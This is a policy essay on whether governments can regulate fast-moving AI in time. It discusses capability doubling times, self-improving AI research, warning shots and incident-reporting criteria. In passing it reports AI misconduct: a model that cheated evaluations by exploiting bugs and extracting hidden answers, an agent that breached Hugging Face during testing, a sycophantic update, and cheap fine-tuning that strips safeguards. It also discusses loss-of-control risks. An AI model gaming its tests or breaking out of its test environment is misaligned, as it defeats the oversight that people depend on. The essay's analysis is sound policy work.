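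Even a catastrophe might not produce safety rules quickly. A Democratic aide reassured Curi that Washington can set partisan differences aside in a real crisis, citing the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue with votes from both parties 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But it took 22 months to pass the main law meant to prevent another crisis, and very few Republicans voted for it.

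## Whether AI moves too fast for government to wait for a shock

Congress passed its financial reform 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, when banks were still doing much the same business. Some people who work on AI policy doubt that governments can wait that long to act on AI. If the technology changes greatly while legislators debate it, a response that was quick enough for the railways could come too late.

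Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe a dilemma for governments. Regulating AI too early may hold back useful inventions or lock in badly designed rules, but waiting may leave a government with no options that would help much. They argue that earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use, whereas AI advances within months. Building a competent regulator also takes years. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution but "much more compressed in time". In his interview for Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he adds that complex societies have often collapsed when technology changed faster than their institutions, partly because incumbents blocked needed changes.

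None of them concludes from AI's speed that government should regulate heavily now. Winter and Bullock want to avoid overregulation in the short term, and one of Hammond's interviewers described him as no fan of pre-emptive rules.

### How much AI changes during a delay

If a measure of AI capability doubles every D months and government takes L months to act, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. For example, a measure that doubles every four months would double three times during a one-year delay, an eightfold increase.

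The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates the horizon for software and research tasks. It has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rate depends on the period measured, and in January METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

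The table applies three doubling times to two past responses and one recent AI law, Illinois's SB 315, which will require audits from 2028.

| Delay | Length | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armagh crash to the railway safety Act | 79 days | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Sputnik to the NASA Act | 298 days | 10 times | 5.4 times | 2.9 times |
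| Signing of SB 315 to the start of audits | About 18 months | 71 times | 23 times | 6.9 times |

The American railway network grew far more slowly, doubling roughly every 12 years between 1860 and 1890. At that rate it would have grown by about half in the seven years between the Safety Appliance Act and the final deadline for automatic couplers. AI's time horizon grows by half in about ten weeks, although miles of track and lengths of task are very different measures.

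The table's rows are not quite comparable, because the first two are delays in passing a law and the third is a delay in enforcing one. Enforcement after Armagh took more than three years on at least one railway. At one doubling every four months, three years allows nine doublings, a 512-fold increase. Speed is therefore a bigger problem for enforcing a law than for passing one.

### How reliable is the time horizon?

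METR gives each model a set of tasks and compares its successes with how long the tasks take people. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

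The longest estimates are the least reliable, since METR has few tasks hard enough to test the best models. In a March analysis, METR (2026) says its suite has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. When METR checked estimates for tasks that people had also completed, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

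The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR repeated its calculation as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Those extra successes would make it a better model, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the new results fitted a steeper curve. Removing the tasks that were already public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to estimate. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs to uncover hidden tests or extracted the expected answer from hidden code. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

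The delay calculation needs only the doubling time, which seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

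Even if an estimated doubling time is correct, each doubling need not represent an equal improvement in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model could pass through that range quickly without improving much.

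*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer assessment that METR published on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The four-month doubling time is therefore strongest as evidence about work with answers that a computer can check.

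### Capability is neither danger nor economic effect

The danger a model poses depends on who uses it, which systems it can reach and how well its safeguards work, as well as on how long a task it can complete. A model that can complete a 20-hour task is therefore not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can complete a 10-hour task. A small improvement might let a model do something harmful for the first time, while a large improvement in writing software might add little risk. The 23-fold growth in the table is no reason to expect 23 times as many accidents before Illinois's audits begin.

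The economic effect is just as hard to infer from a time horizon, because ordinary work is messier than a test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's figures with data on research tasks inside two AI companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap was predictable, because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field might finish up to ten times faster.

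But OpenAI's own figures also show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at a modest success rate probably grew by a factor of about two or more in seven months. Naam found that task length grew much more slowly at an 80% success rate.

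This difference matters for policy because a company that wants to replace an employee needs a system that works nearly every time, while a hacker can often repeat a failed attack. An agent that succeeds in 46% of attempts could therefore be dangerous long before it is dependable enough for a bank or a hospital to trust.

### Preparation can shorten the delay

Government can do little about D unless it is willing to slow AI development, but it has some control over L. The two quick responses in the table relied heavily on work that officials and engineers had already done, but after the 2008 crisis Congress had to settle a much larger set of rules. At the four-month rate, AI's time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 during a delay like the one after Armagh, and by a factor of about 45 during the 22 months that the financial reform took.

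AI would also keep advancing between a law's passage and the date its rules take effect. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to publish safety standards for AI. The time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in those six months, and by a factor of 23 in the 18 months before most of the proposed SAFE AI Act would take effect. A rule could still be useful despite this growth. A duty to report accidents, for example, applies equally well to weak and very capable models.

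The old cases show that legislatures can act in months when much of the work is already done, so they are not evidence that legislatures are too slow for AI. But the pace of the technology limits how long preparation can take. British inspectors could promote the same brake for 12 years because trains changed slowly. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts of AI progress for the whole of 2026. On 5 March, after 50 days, which is less time than Parliament needed to act after Armagh, she wrote that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

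### Will AI spread slowly enough to leave time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that discussions of how fast AI is moving give too much weight to what AI can do in a test. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own obstacles. Companies have to reorganise work, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and hospitals and other safety-critical organisations have good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if models improve quickly.

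People who expect AI to spread slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. Early factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came only after owners redesigned factories around many small motors, about 40 years after the first power stations. If AI spreads in a similar way, its harms should appear gradually and in some places before others, so governments would have time to learn from small accidents.

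Early data on adoption supported this view. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, though trust may still be an obstacle, as the title of *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* suggests. Kapoor still holds the same general view. Newsroom America reports that in November he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and thought much more work was needed to understand what AI can do.

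The argument is strong for harms that depend on wide use, such as large job losses. Governments would probably see these coming in employment figures, though perhaps only shortly beforehand, because companies can adopt software over the internet without building infrastructure like railways. The argument is weaker for harms that a few people or systems can cause. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was part of a test of an unreleased model, so the break-in didn't depend on anyone outside OpenAI adopting the model.

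Slow adoption elsewhere also does not slow AI research, because the companies that build AI are among its heaviest users. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These companies already have the expertise they need and can change how they work without waiting for hospitals or schools.

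### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, and the better AI helps them still more, capability could grow faster and faster. In the strongest version of this process, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI designs its own successors without human help. Recursive self-improvement would undermine the delay calculation, which assumes a constant doubling time.

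Suppose, for example, that the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. All future doublings would then take at most 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months in total, which is less time than Congress took to pass its financial reform. The 20% figure is invented, and shortages of chips, electricity or data would stop the process at some point. If these shortages made each doubling take as long as the last, growth would stay exponential and no explosion would occur.

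The best available evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate uses an index of benchmark scores and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

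There are several reasons to treat METR's estimate of the acceleration with caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because the employees had answered quick, informal polls and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

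The public also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgement about evidence that its staff found hard to interpret.

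Humans still direct the research. METR concluded that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck over the next year, though Infobae reports that it had little confidence in this prediction.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and extra AI labour would help less if they ran short of it. The recent acceleration suggests that computing power is not yet a tight limit on progress, but Davidson thinks it could become one.

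### Could the shock come too late?

People worry most that AI will become very dangerous inside a company before it does any harm the public can see. Anthropic's fastest progress, for instance, involved models it had not released. A legislature waiting for a disaster would learn little from the fact that none had happened yet, and the first one might be too large to recover from. Railway accidents were terrible for the people involved, but they never threatened Parliament's ability to pass a law afterwards.

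In November, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that AI would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both but reports that most people even in their small community expect such extreme risks in a few years, not months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that a plan should work whether that automation arrives then or later.

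These forecasts are too uncertain to set a timetable for Congress, but even a small chance that the first disaster is irreversible makes waiting for one a bad strategy. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, says that now is the time to prepare for self-improving AI.

Better information could prompt government to act without a disaster. METR's report was an indicator in Kingdon's sense, like the railway casualty figures that President Harrison sent to Congress. It changed some forecasters' minds within days. But the Interstate Commerce Commission collected its figures every year under a law, whereas METR saw Anthropic's data because the company invited it in. METR also published two days after the midterm elections, when most political journalists were busy with the results.

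AI may also give early warning. The breach of Hugging Face in July was arguably a warning shot. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 in the 141 days between the breach's disclosure and 4 December. Congress had a draft bill on safety testing before the breach but had still passed no law by then. In that case the shock came in time, and political disagreement delayed Congress more than the speed of AI did.

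## Whether AI is too changeable to give a clear shock or a fixed target for law

The Hugging Face breach was fairly easy to interpret because OpenAI soon acknowledged its role. Other AI accidents may be harder to recognise, and the systems behind them harder to regulate, because AI is so changeable. Trains and rockets changed much less, so the laws that governed them may be a poor guide to regulating AI.

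Changeability covers four properties, which cause different problems for legislators. People can copy and move AI, a single model serves many purposes, models change after release, and AI's part in a harm can be hard to prove.

### Copying and moving

A railway company had to buy each locomotive and could run it only on tracks. Rockets needed factories, launch sites and thousands of specialists. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad within hours. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had put the model's weights on the public internet, and Meta could not get the copies back.

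Other developers, such as DeepSeek, publish their weights deliberately. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap depends on the test and the date. But if it remains a matter of months, rules that cover only closed models will not keep a dangerous capability out of public hands for long.

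Copying also limits what a law can achieve after a shock. Parliament could make companies fit brakes to trains that were already running, because the companies still had the trains. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, a company could not obey a shutdown order for copies that other people had downloaded. This seriously weakens the railway precedent for open-weight models, but it matters much less for closed models, which include most of the strongest ones.

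### Serving many purposes

Railways carried coal, soldiers and schoolchildren, but a collision posed much the same danger whatever was on board, so one group of inspectors could deal with it. A single AI model can draft a contract, diagnose a rash and look for weaknesses in a bank's software, and these uses involve different dangers and need different experts.

American agencies already divide the work of overseeing AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees self-driving cars, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers. Each agency knows its field, but a flaw in one widely used model could look like unrelated problems in a hospital, a car and a bank. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar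 gap between countries. Regulators notice some AI incidents only through the damage in one sector, while the cause may lie in another jurisdiction.

AI's many uses are mostly a problem of organisation. The European Union leaves most uses of AI to national authorities and has a central office for general-purpose models. Rockets had more than one purpose too, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without restricting the missiles that used the same technology.

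### Changing after release

Railway companies changed their trains one vehicle at a time, but an AI developer can change a model for millions of users overnight. Users can also connect the model to new tools or train it further. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The results of a safety test may therefore soon be out of date.

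Some regulators already deal with products that change. American law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so the manufacturer does not have to apply again for each change. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Qi's experiment used far less, so the rule would not have applied to it.

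AI's changeability can also help enforcement, because developers can correct a model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter users too much. American railroads needed more than seven years to replace their couplers. As long as the developer still controls the model, changes after release do little to weaken the precedents.

### Legal thresholds that age

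Policymakers needed a way to decide which models to regulate, and several chose the amount of computation used in training. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, but they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

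A common estimate of training computation is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, required further training but probably stayed below both thresholds.

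Better methods also make any fixed threshold less useful. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers 32 months later. At that rate of halving, a developer could by then match a model at the 2023 threshold with a sixteenth of the computation, about 6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI also counted more than 30 models over 10^25 by June 2025 because budgets had grown, although many of these models were no longer near the frontier.

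The EU law lets the Commission change the compute threshold and designate models that fall below it. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. The British railway law of 1889 aged better because it described what a brake had to do instead of naming a design. An AI law could likewise refer to what a model can do in tests, though such results are less certain than a count of operations. Since thresholds go out of date, regulators should be able to revise a law that uses them, but this is a weak reason to postpone passing one.

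### Proving that AI caused a harm

When two freight cars crushed a brakeman, nobody doubted that coupling them had killed him. An AI model often contributes only information or persuasion, and a person carries out the harmful act. In November 2025, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody has confirmed whether AI was involved. The accused man was a doctor who already knew some toxicology.

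Governments can act on slow harms without tracing each case to its cause. The United States restricted CFCs because chemists had explained how they could destroy ozone, even though nobody could link one person's skin cancer to one spray can. A shock leaves less time to act, because public attention may last only weeks. General Hutchinson explained the Armagh rail crash within a month, but if investigators need a year to establish what an AI system did, legislators may have lost interest by then. Uncertainty about causes therefore weakens the comparison between AI and Armagh more than the comparison between AI and ozone.

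### Would people recognise a warning shot?

In 2026 a group of researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than any human) set out eight criteria for a successful warning shot. They applied the criteria to several possible events, including a pandemic started with AI's help and an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. The table summarises their reasoning.

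| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible, since safeguards are imperfect | Plausible, since similar attacks already happen |
| Early enough to allow a response | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Plausible |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it interrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because attacks may worsen gradually |
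| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Causes a backlash against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely unless the damage is severe |
| A policy response is ready | Not graded | Not graded |

They did not grade the last criterion because it depends mostly on what people have done beforehand.

It would be hard to prove that AI had helped cause a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if they traced a virus to an attacker, it might contain no sign that AI had helped to design it. An AI company's records could reveal AI's role, but companies may keep a conversation only if their software flags it as dangerous. Software that failed to block a request may also have failed to flag it. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or use an open-weight model on a private computer.

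The public might also draw the opposite lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that opposes building superintelligence, suggests that AI companies could respond to an AI-made bioweapon by demanding freedom to build better defences faster. A disaster that seems likely to bring restraint, as Armagh did, could instead accelerate AI development, as Sputnik accelerated the space race.

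Past cyberattacks show that the public reacts more to disruption than to technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol.

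The researchers may overestimate how easily cyberattacks can be attributed to AI. Investigators found clear signs of AI agents in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, but AI's role in an attack on Minnesota water utilities in July 2026 remained unconfirmed. If nearly every hacker uses AI, people may also stop blaming AI and blame only the hackers.

On the other hand, history suggests that an event can lead to regulation without meeting all eight criteria. Inspectors had warned about weak brakes for years before Armagh, so they had reason to expect such a crash. It also did not turn the public against railways, and Parliament only required companies to make them safer. The researchers want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they would count a similar response to an AI accident as a failure. An event could fall short of their criteria and still lead to audits or compulsory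 incident reports.

The number of events also matters. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the seven graded criteria, independently of the others, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. With five such events, the chance that at least one would meet all seven rises to 69%. These figures are invented, and people might grow used to repeated attacks, but doubts about any particular warning shot are not evidence that none will work.

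### Testing criteria on real incidents

Governments could decide in advance which incidents need a response, so that less depends on public reaction. Gomez and colleagues designed a separate set of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. An assessor asks these questions in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? (Military uses are not.)
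3. Did AI give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a dangerous model's weights, or did an AI system escape its developer's control?
4. Is the incident part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm?
6. Is it spreading across borders?
7. Will irreversible damage affect other countries?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems share?

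A yes to the third question triggers immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that there may be little time to intervene, and that a developer who discovers its weights were stolen usually cannot see what the thief does with them.

The team tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of them.

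| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hacking with Anthropic's Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database of credentials for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a software developer |
| No action | The alleged ricin plot; Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

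The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, but badly for harm that accumulates. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but for most of them nobody could tell whether they would have been well without the chatbot. Neither this harm nor the deepfakes reached the "severe" level in any single category. According to one passage, both escalated because they crossed borders, although according to another, the severity check caught the deepfakes. The severity scale also did not account for the children among the victims.

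A continuing harm is also a problem because it would trigger an international response every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial regulators, who accept that some fraud always happens and step in when losses rise well above the usual level.

Some information lies outside AI companies. None of the developers' systems detected the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered. The military exclusion also removed what would have been the most severe of the ten incidents.

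The same team designed the test's criteria, chose the incidents and judged them, and other assessors might have reached different results. No international body is yet responsible for responding when an incident qualifies.

The study is most useful for finding gaps in existing law. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it might not have qualified on that ground, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Neither SB 53 nor the binding text of the EU AI Act requires companies to report near misses. Aviation regulators collect such reports, and similar reporting in the nuclear industry might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

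### Why counting incidents is not enough

President Harrison could tell Congress how many railway workers had died, and the Interstate Commerce Commission also knew how many the railroads employed. Without a measure of how widely a technology is used, nobody can tell whether it is becoming more dangerous or just more common. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reported AI incidents could mean greater danger, wider use or more news coverage.

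Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving car incidents from 2014 to 2025. The average incident entered the records 170 days late, long enough for the time horizon to more than double at the recent pace of AI progress. Self-driving car incidents are also easier to track than chatbot incidents, because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven, and chatbots have no equivalent requirement. Even for cars, a statistical model could not reliably determine the level of risk from media reports alone, so the researchers recommend that expert panels interpret the data, as public health officials do in an epidemic.

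Common definitions would help too. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries could compare reports while keeping their own laws. Governments could introduce such reporting without deciding whether AI is an extreme danger.

### Chips, data centres and a few companies

Building the most advanced AI models requires a great deal of physical equipment, even though the software may be changeable. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Developers train models in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies can afford this, and officials know where to find them. Frontier AI resembles a railway in that its owners cannot easily hide or move their expensive equipment.

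A country can see a rival's buildings without knowing everything that happens inside them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticises a proposal under which the United States and China would watch each other's AI development and threaten sabotage if either came close to dominance. The article warns that a country could miss an important advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. This is a serious objection to rivals relying on spying, but a weaker one to domestic regulation, because a regulator can demand records and send inspectors.

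Regulating equipment also gives a government more control over training a model than over using one, because a person who downloads an open-weight model needs far less hardware to run it than its developer needed to train it. If training became cheaper, controls on chips would gradually become less effective too, though companies at the frontier would probably still want as many chips as they could get.

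Railroads, like AI, crossed borders. They outgrew state law, and Congress began regulating interstate rates after the Wabash ruling. But no legislature has that kind of authority over the United States and China. The railroads are therefore a good precedent for replacing conflicting state AI laws with a national one, while the Outer Space Treaty is a better guide to agreements between countries.

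### Rules for models or rules for companies

If models change too quickly to be a fixed target, a law could regulate the companies that build them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made this case for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025. They suggested that rules cover companies above a certain size, measured for instance by spending on AI research, instead of models above a computing threshold.

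| Situation | Rule for models | Rule for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps updating its model | Must define when an update creates a new model | Applies throughout |
| Training becomes cheaper | May miss capable models | May miss capable small companies |
| An unreleased model causes harm | May not apply before release | Can cover internal tests |
| A stranger modifies an open-weight model | Might apply, if officials can find the person | Usually does not apply |

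Rules for companies would have suited the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a developer's own test. They also resemble railway laws that did not have to be rewritten whenever a company bought a different locomotive. Parliament made companies report on their brakes and signals, and Congress later let a commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts.

Rules aimed at large companies can miss dangers that come from elsewhere. SB 53 combines a test of the model with a test of the company, covering developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placing its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small laboratory with an efficient model could escape both tests. Once a company has published a model's weights, supervising the company does not control the people who have downloaded them, so a regulator would have to assess the danger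 before publication.

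## Whether to wait for a crisis, and what can be prepared before one

Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, also argues that government should usually wait to write rules until it can see a problem clearly. He was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He takes advanced AI seriously. In a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

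### The case for waiting

Ball thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public is supposed to want something before officials do it. He also worries that early rules are hard to undo. For example, open-weight models might keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, in which case restricting them would increase that danger. But they might turn out to be too dangerous to allow. Ball said he did not know which was true, and a legislature acting now would have to guess.

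His other main reason is that nobody knows what form AI will take. Future systems might learn new skills on the job because developers have given them a much larger working memory, with the underlying model unchanged, or because developers have found a way for a model to keep updating its own weights. Ball thinks rules much like today's could work for the first kind of system, but the second would pose quite different risks.

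He accepts early action when a threat is well defined. Mathematicians know that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so governments have already set standards for replacing it. He puts biosecurity and defence against hacking in a similar category.

Ball also changes his mind as evidence arrives. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 the next year, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had convinced him that AI was improving quickly. No disaster had occurred in between. The evidence he was waiting for can come from a new model or a test result, without anyone being hurt.

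By 2026 Ball was more open to government action. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release generally, he responded in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that leaving AI entirely to the market was unlikely to work. He still opposed licensing, arguing that a single agency could not understand so many different risks and would have too much power. He preferred that private organisations verify companies' safety claims.

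In June 2026 Ball joined OpenAI, which gives him a stake in the outcome, although he kept the right to publish his own views. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he expected the most important decisions about AI to be made increasingly before a model's release, when rules that apply only after release would not cover them. This weakens his case for a reactive government, because if the crucial evidence is inside companies, officials can't react to it unless someone has already arranged for them to see it.

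### What waiting could cost

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, replied that government might act too late if it waited for certainty. He added that officials could learn from early rules and improve them, and that AI would never be stable enough for there to be a perfect time to act. The risk of acting too late is his strongest point, because the first disaster might be irreversible, and a smaller one might not meet enough of the eight warning-shot criteria to prompt a response.

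A simple comparison shows when waiting makes sense. Let q be the chance that an early rule turns out to be a mistake, and R the cost of that mistake. Let h be the chance that, while government waits, a harm occurs that the rule would have prevented, and H the cost of that harm. Waiting is better if:

q × R > h × H

Suppose a duty to report accidents has a 50% chance of being a mistake that wastes $10 million, for an expected cost of $5 million. If it also has a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm, waiting has an expected cost of $100 million, so government should act. A ban on training large models might also have a 50% chance of being a mistake, but one that costs $1 trillion. With the same 1% chance of preventing harm, that harm would have to exceed $50 trillion for the ban to be worthwhile.

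All these figures are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will put H far above $50 trillion and may favour a ban. Ball's argument works well against sweeping rules if the danger is moderate, but is much weaker against rules that cost little and are easy to repeal.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy called radical optionality, based on this difference. Government would avoid burdensome rules for now but spend heavily on its ability to regulate well later. Companies would report their safety tests and security measures to the federal government, and independent auditors would eventually check them. Winter and Bullock estimate that a Biden-era proposal for such reports, which the government abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

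They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when the company has broken no law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much funding. A reserve corps of outside experts could advise officials in an emergency. Agencies, rather than legislatures, would decide which models the rules covered.

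Winter and Bullock think government should spend almost without limit on such measures, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That goes too far, because few people have the necessary expertise, and those working on a poor programme cannot work on a better one. But most of the proposals are cheap and would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be very dangerous.

Winter and Bullock omit broader emergency powers from their strategy because officials could abuse them. A government that followed their advice might therefore see a disaster coming and still lack the legal authority to prevent it.

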